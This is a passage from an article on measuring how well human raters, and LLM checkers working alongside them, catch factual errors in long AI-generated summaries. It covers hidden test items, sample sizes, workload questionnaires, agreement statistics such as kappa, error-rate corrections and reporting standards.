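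The checker's score of 87.2% is probably too high, because the checker had helped to revise the labels it was scored against. The same system with GPT-5 supplied the verdicts for the final expert review. Whenever an expert was persuaded by a verdict, the label changed to match it, even if the verdict was wrong. The score also cannot be compared with the experts' 60.8%, because it covers all 621 test claims and theirs covers only the hidden items.

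Other comparisons also favour models. The checker that Jain and colleagues used was right on 87.7% of the full set of sentences, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several raters. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a model with access to checking tools agreed with the correct labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But without the tools, GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 63% to 78% depending only on the prompt and how the researchers read its answers. Newer models are probably more accurate than these, but developers still have to test the particular prompt they use.

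There is less evidence on summaries. Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing any model's verdict. Their best automatic judge, the fairly small model Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection. A weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29%. At Qwen3-32B's rate, a judge would disagree with a person on two or three of 20 sentences, which is more than the number of errors in many summaries. The person may have been wrong in some of these disagreements.

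Raters and a model can also split the work. Jain and colleagues ran their checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of matching answers as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. The combined verdicts were right on 89.3% of all sentences, and on 91.3% when the people could see the evidence the model had selected. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the assisted raters worked later and some may have taken part before. In a round after that, when raters apparently had no help, the combined verdicts were right on 90.3%.

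In this arrangement, people never see the claims on which the model is confidently wrong. The overall figures imply that the model misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, which is roughly three quarters of the mistakes left in the best combined result. A developer who splits the work this way should therefore also have people judge a random sample of the claims the model was sure about, without showing them its verdict.

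## Measuring whether raters are overloaded

A developer who changes raters' time limit, form or help needs to know whether the raters now catch more errors. The most direct measure is their accuracy on hidden test items, which are claims with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. The summaries' scores can't show whether raters catch more errors, because raters who miss more errors give higher scores.

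### Building hidden test items

Planted errors are informative only if they resemble real ones. Huang and colleagues collected errors that models had made in research reports, sorted them by cause, and based the errors in their hidden items on the resulting list. The causes included mishandling sources (such as citing a paper that doesn't exist), faulty analysis (such as reversing cause and effect) and generalising too far (such as dropping a qualifier). A similar list for stories would probably include wrong speakers, wrong causes and events in the wrong order.

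Suppose the model originally wrote, "She works out from the logbook that someone switched the beacon off on purpose." Changing the start to "He tells her" and cutting the logbook produces claim 14. The person who makes the change knows where the true version comes from, so they usually have far less to check than a rater. Claim 14 is an exception, because they also have to make sure that Dorn never tells Mara this elsewhere. They should then reread the whole summary, because if a later sentence still credits Mara with the discovery, raters can spot the error without opening the story.

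The test also needs supported claims, or a rater who rejects everything will get full marks. Huang and colleagues had a model check that the cited paper supported each of these claims, and then a person confirmed it. Easy items like theirs may make false alarms look rarer than they are, so some supported claims should require the rater to combine two passages or make an inference.

The share of false claims should stay close to the real one, since people search less hard when errors are rare, but this is difficult to achieve. In the batch of 2,000 claims from the first section, 5% are false. Adding 100 altered claims raises the share to 9.5%, and bringing it back to 5% would take another 1,900 true claims, or about 22 hours of a rater's time at 41.4 seconds each. A rise to 9.5% seems acceptable. Huang and colleagues' hidden items made up a quarter of the work and were mostly false, so at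 least a fifth of what their experts saw was false.

Finally, someone should confirm every answer against the relevant passages, as Huang and colleagues' experts did, and the developer should drop any item still in dispute.

Attention checks can catch raters who aren't reading, but they don't measure overload. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, had people compare pairs of model responses and included some identical pairs as checks. Anyone who is reading will notice that the two responses are identical, so an overloaded rater can pass every check of this kind and still miss a claim in a long summary.

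### How many items a test needs

If a rater's true accuracy is p, the standard error of their score on n independent items is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points with 20 items and 4 points with 100. The 95% margin is about twice as large, so a score of 80% on 20 items is compatible with a true accuracy of about 62% to 98%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

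We can measure missed errors only on false items. If 100 hidden items include false claims at the real rate of 5%, the catch rate (the share of false claims that a rater flags) is based on only five claims. For a rater who catches 60% of errors, the standard error of the catch rate is 22 percentage points with five false items and 4.9 with 100.

Detecting a change in a rater's accuracy takes even more hidden items than estimating the accuracy itself. Suppose a rater judges 50 hidden items in the first half of a session and 50 in the second, and is about 80% accurate. The difference between the halves has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a 10-point fall could easily be chance. Most projects will have to pool results from several raters to detect any decline.

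Pooled items are not all independent, because raters who misunderstand a story may get several of its claims wrong. To account for this, Huang and colleagues randomly resampled whole reports, with replacement, 20,000 times and looked at how much the results varied.

### Telling overload from carelessness and unclear rules

A low score on hidden items could come from overload, but also from carelessness or from instructions that leave cases open. Plotting the catch rate and the false-alarm rate against a few other measurements can help to tell these apart:

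| Measurement | Overload | Carelessness | Unclear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the session | Accuracy falls as the session goes on | Low from the start | No clear change |
| Number of claims and length of source | Accuracy falls as they grow | Low even for short material | Little effect |
| Time used | Close to the limit, or rushed towards the end | Short, whatever the length | Normal, but longer on borderline claims |
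| Errors missed | Small details and scattered evidence | Even obvious errors | Inferences and other borderline cases |
| Same claim judged twice | Verdicts change more in long tasks | Verdicts often change | Raters repeat themselves but differ from each other |

These expectations are reasonable but untested, and real raters will often show a mixture. A bored rater may also get worse during a session. The plots can also be misleading if every rater gets the summaries in the same order, because the last ones may just be harder. Giving Mara's story first to half of the raters and last to the other half would show whether raters get worse or the later summaries are harder.

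Repeated claims, as in the last row, can be used without knowing the correct answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this as using raters as the experts who check their own work. The main difficulty is that people may remember their first verdict. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) hid repeats in separate batches, spaced out in time, so that graders wouldn't look up and copy their earlier grades. For summaries, equivalent claims from two models' summaries of the same source would be less obvious repeats.

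In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, people rated some pairs of responses twice, with a long delay in between and the order of the responses reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The correlation between different people's ratings of how similar two responses were in meaning was only 0.45. The disagreement between raters looks more like a difference in standards than lapses of attention, although an average change and a correlation aren't directly comparable.

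A rater can be consistent and still miss many errors. Suppose a rater catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones, and that mistakes are independent each time. If 5% of claims are false, this rater gives the same verdict twice on 92% of all claims, but on only 52% of the false ones (0.6² + 0.4²). Agreement on false claims would be 100% if the rater always missed the same errors, which would suggest a misunderstanding rather than a lapse. Some of the repeated claims should therefore be planted errors.

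Huang and colleagues report that their experts' decisions were 92.7% consistent with those they had made about a month earlier. However, the experts could see the models' verdicts and reasoning the second time, so this figure doesn't measure how consistent they would be without that information.

### Asking raters about their workload

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed in the 1980s. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The version in *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023) has a 100-point scale for each, in steps of five. People rate how much time pressure they felt "due to the pace at which the tasks or task elements occurred".

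In the original procedure, people also judge which of the six contributed most to their workload, and their answers set the weights in the total. Researchers often skip this step. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) argues that skipping it loses useful information about individuals, and that modern survey software makes the step easy. For raters of summaries, the separate scores are probably more useful than any total, because physical demand hardly matters and high time pressure needs a different remedy from high frustration.

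*Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out that people fill in the NASA-TLX questionnaire only after a task. The questionnaire therefore can't show which claim was too much for them. Asking after each source would be more precise than asking at the end of the day. *Synthetic TLX* also mentions that some scholars suspect researchers use NASA-TLX partly out of habit.

A more serious limit is that raters can feel less burdened and still make more mistakes. In the CSIRO experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read a model's explanations reported the lowest workload and missed the most errors. Skimming also lowers the workload. A high workload score is good evidence of overload if accuracy on hidden items is also falling, but a low score alone isn't evidence that raters are doing well.

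### Why agreement misleads

Agreement between raters is easier to measure than accuracy because nobody needs to know the right answers. But overloaded raters may take the same shortcut. Suppose two hurried raters both accept any claim whose names and places appear together in the story. They will agree on all 20 claims about Mara, and both will wrongly accept claim 14. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that tight deadlines may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

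Second raters may also defer to the first, as Huang and colleagues noticed in their pilot. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) studied people who revised existing error marks on translations. They changed their own earlier marks least, other people's more, and automatic marks most. Agreement with a visible verdict therefore depends partly on its source. The second pass was still useful, mainly because raters found errors that the first pass had missed.

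Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, causes another problem when errors are rare. The table shows what happens to two raters who each catch 60% of false claims and wrongly flag 3% of true ones, with independent mistakes. Only the share of false claims changes:

| | 50% of claims false | 5% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag the claim | 18.0% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Only one flags it | 26.9% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
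| Neither flags it | 55.0% | 90.2% | 93.3% |
| Observed agreement | 73.1% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| Chance agreement | 56.8% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| Kappa (from unrounded figures) | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

In the middle column, each rater flags 5.85% of claims. Two people who flagged that many at random would agree on 0.0585² + 0.9415² = 89.0% of claims. Raw agreement is 92.1%, so kappa is (0.921 − 0.890)/(1 − 0.890) = 0.28. As errors become rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, even though the raters are as good as before. A developer whose summarizer improves could easily mistake the fall in kappa for a decline in the raters' performance.

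In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a collection of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. Raters with those approval rates would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa was −0.011. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare labels, was 0.894.

The higher figure doesn't show that the raters were careful, because two raters who approved 95% of items at random, without reading them, would get an AC1 of about 0.895. When nearly every verdict is the same, researchers can't use any agreement statistic to distinguish careful raters from careless ones; they need items with known answers. Publishing the counts behind the statistic, as *BanTMedQA* does, still helps because readers can see how often both raters flagged the same item.

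### Correcting a score for rater error

Hidden items also make it possible to correct a summarizer's score. Raters flag some of the false claims and, by mistake, some of the true ones:

flagged rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Here the true rate is the share of claims that are really false. Solving for it gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

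If raters flag 7% of claims, catch 60% of errors and raise false alarms on 1% of true claims, the actual error rate is (0.07 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 10%. Differences between models also look smaller in the raw flag rates. With these raters, a 10-point difference in actual error rates appears as 5.9 points.

The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same for people. The paper also shows how to calculate the uncertainty. Suppose the 7% comes from 2,000 claims, the catch rate from 100 hidden false items, and the false-alarm rate from 100 hidden true ones. The paper's variance formula then gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%.

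More than half of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which in this example is estimated from one false alarm in 100 items. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then adding items of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Here, that means nearly two true items for every false one.

Rechecking the flagged claims can work better. If someone rechecks all 140 and finds that 122 are really false, the calculation no longer includes the false alarms. The estimated share of false claims is (122/2,000)/0.6, still about 10%, and the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, assuming the recheck is right. The developer then needs hidden items that are true mainly as a safeguard.

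The correction becomes unstable when raters catch errors only slightly more often than they raise false alarms, because it then divides by a number close to zero. It can also produce a negative rate if raters flag fewer claims than their false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero.

A low flagged rate is also weak evidence of accuracy when raters miss most errors. If a rater catches one error in five and flags none of 100 claims, up to about 15% of the claims could still be false. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a model that checks automated transactions, goes further, arguing that a report of no errors puts no limit on the true error rate unless people check independently.

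### When one model's errors are harder to spot

The correction assumes that raters catch real errors as often as planted ones, and every model's errors equally often. The second assumption is likely to fail when a developer compares an old summarizer with a new one. Suppose that 10% of each model's claims are false and that raters raise false alarms on 1% of true claims. The old model gets names wrong, and raters catch 80% of its errors. The new one makes subtle mistakes like claim 14, and they catch 40%:

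| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Flagged rate | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| Corrected with a shared catch rate of 60% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Corrected with each model's own catch rate | 10% | 10% |

The new model appears to make little more than half as many errors. Applying the same correction to both models makes the comparison more misleading, because it widens the gap from 4 points to nearly 7. The new model could have errors in 15% of its claims and still look better, because its flagged rate would be 6.9%.

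*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this, in which a language model marked two models' answers to biology questions. The difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models put the worse one ahead with high confidence. Human raters may be less erratic, but they too catch some kinds of error far more often than others.

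Each model therefore needs its own hidden items, made by altering its summaries to include the kinds of errors it actually makes. This doubles the work of comparing two models. If the catch rates are similar, later comparisons of the same models can use one shared set of hidden items.

### What published studies disclose

Few published studies give enough detail for a reader to make any of these corrections. The survey by Krishna and colleagues includes 44 papers that had people rate long summaries. Of these, 33 used several raters per summary, but only 12 reported how well their raters agreed, and only two released their raw ratings.

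In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucinations, which are statements by a model that its source or the facts don't support. About half were of summaries. Only eight reported all ten details that Schmidtová and colleagues considered essential, such as who the raters were and what instructions they had. Among the evaluations that reported agreement between raters, it was high in 20 and low in only two. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers sometimes don't report agreement when it is poor.

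The largest review, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers on long-form text. The typical paper had three raters and 170 rated samples. More than half reported seven or fewer of 20 basic details, even though Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. Only 6% described filtering out poor ratings, for example with attention checks, and none used a power analysis to work out beforehand how many samples they needed.

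| | Long summaries, 2018–2022 | Hallucinations, 2019–2024 | Long-form text, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies with human evaluation | 44 | 64 | 284 |
| Reported agreement | 27% | 58% | 46% |
| Gave the raters' instructions | 20% (instructions or interface) | 72% | about 50% |
| Described quality control | no figure | about 35% | 22% |

The surveys counted different things, so the columns don't show a trend. Neither of the two recent surveys covers how much time raters had. It is not among the hallucination survey's ten essential details or Mei and colleagues' 37 questions. Readers of a typical paper can't tell how long raters were given.

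Anyone who publishes ratings of long summaries should report:

- the time allowed and the time used, with reading time separate and the spread between raters as well as the median
- the length of the sources, the number of claims per summary, and how many summaries each rater checked in a session
- the full instructions, how raters were paid, and any passages or model verdicts they saw
- the number of hidden items, how closely they copied real errors, and who confirmed the answers
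- the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, each with a margin of error
- how often both raters, one rater or neither flagged a claim, and whether they could see each other's verdicts
- each model's flagged rate and corrected rate, with the catch rate behind the correction
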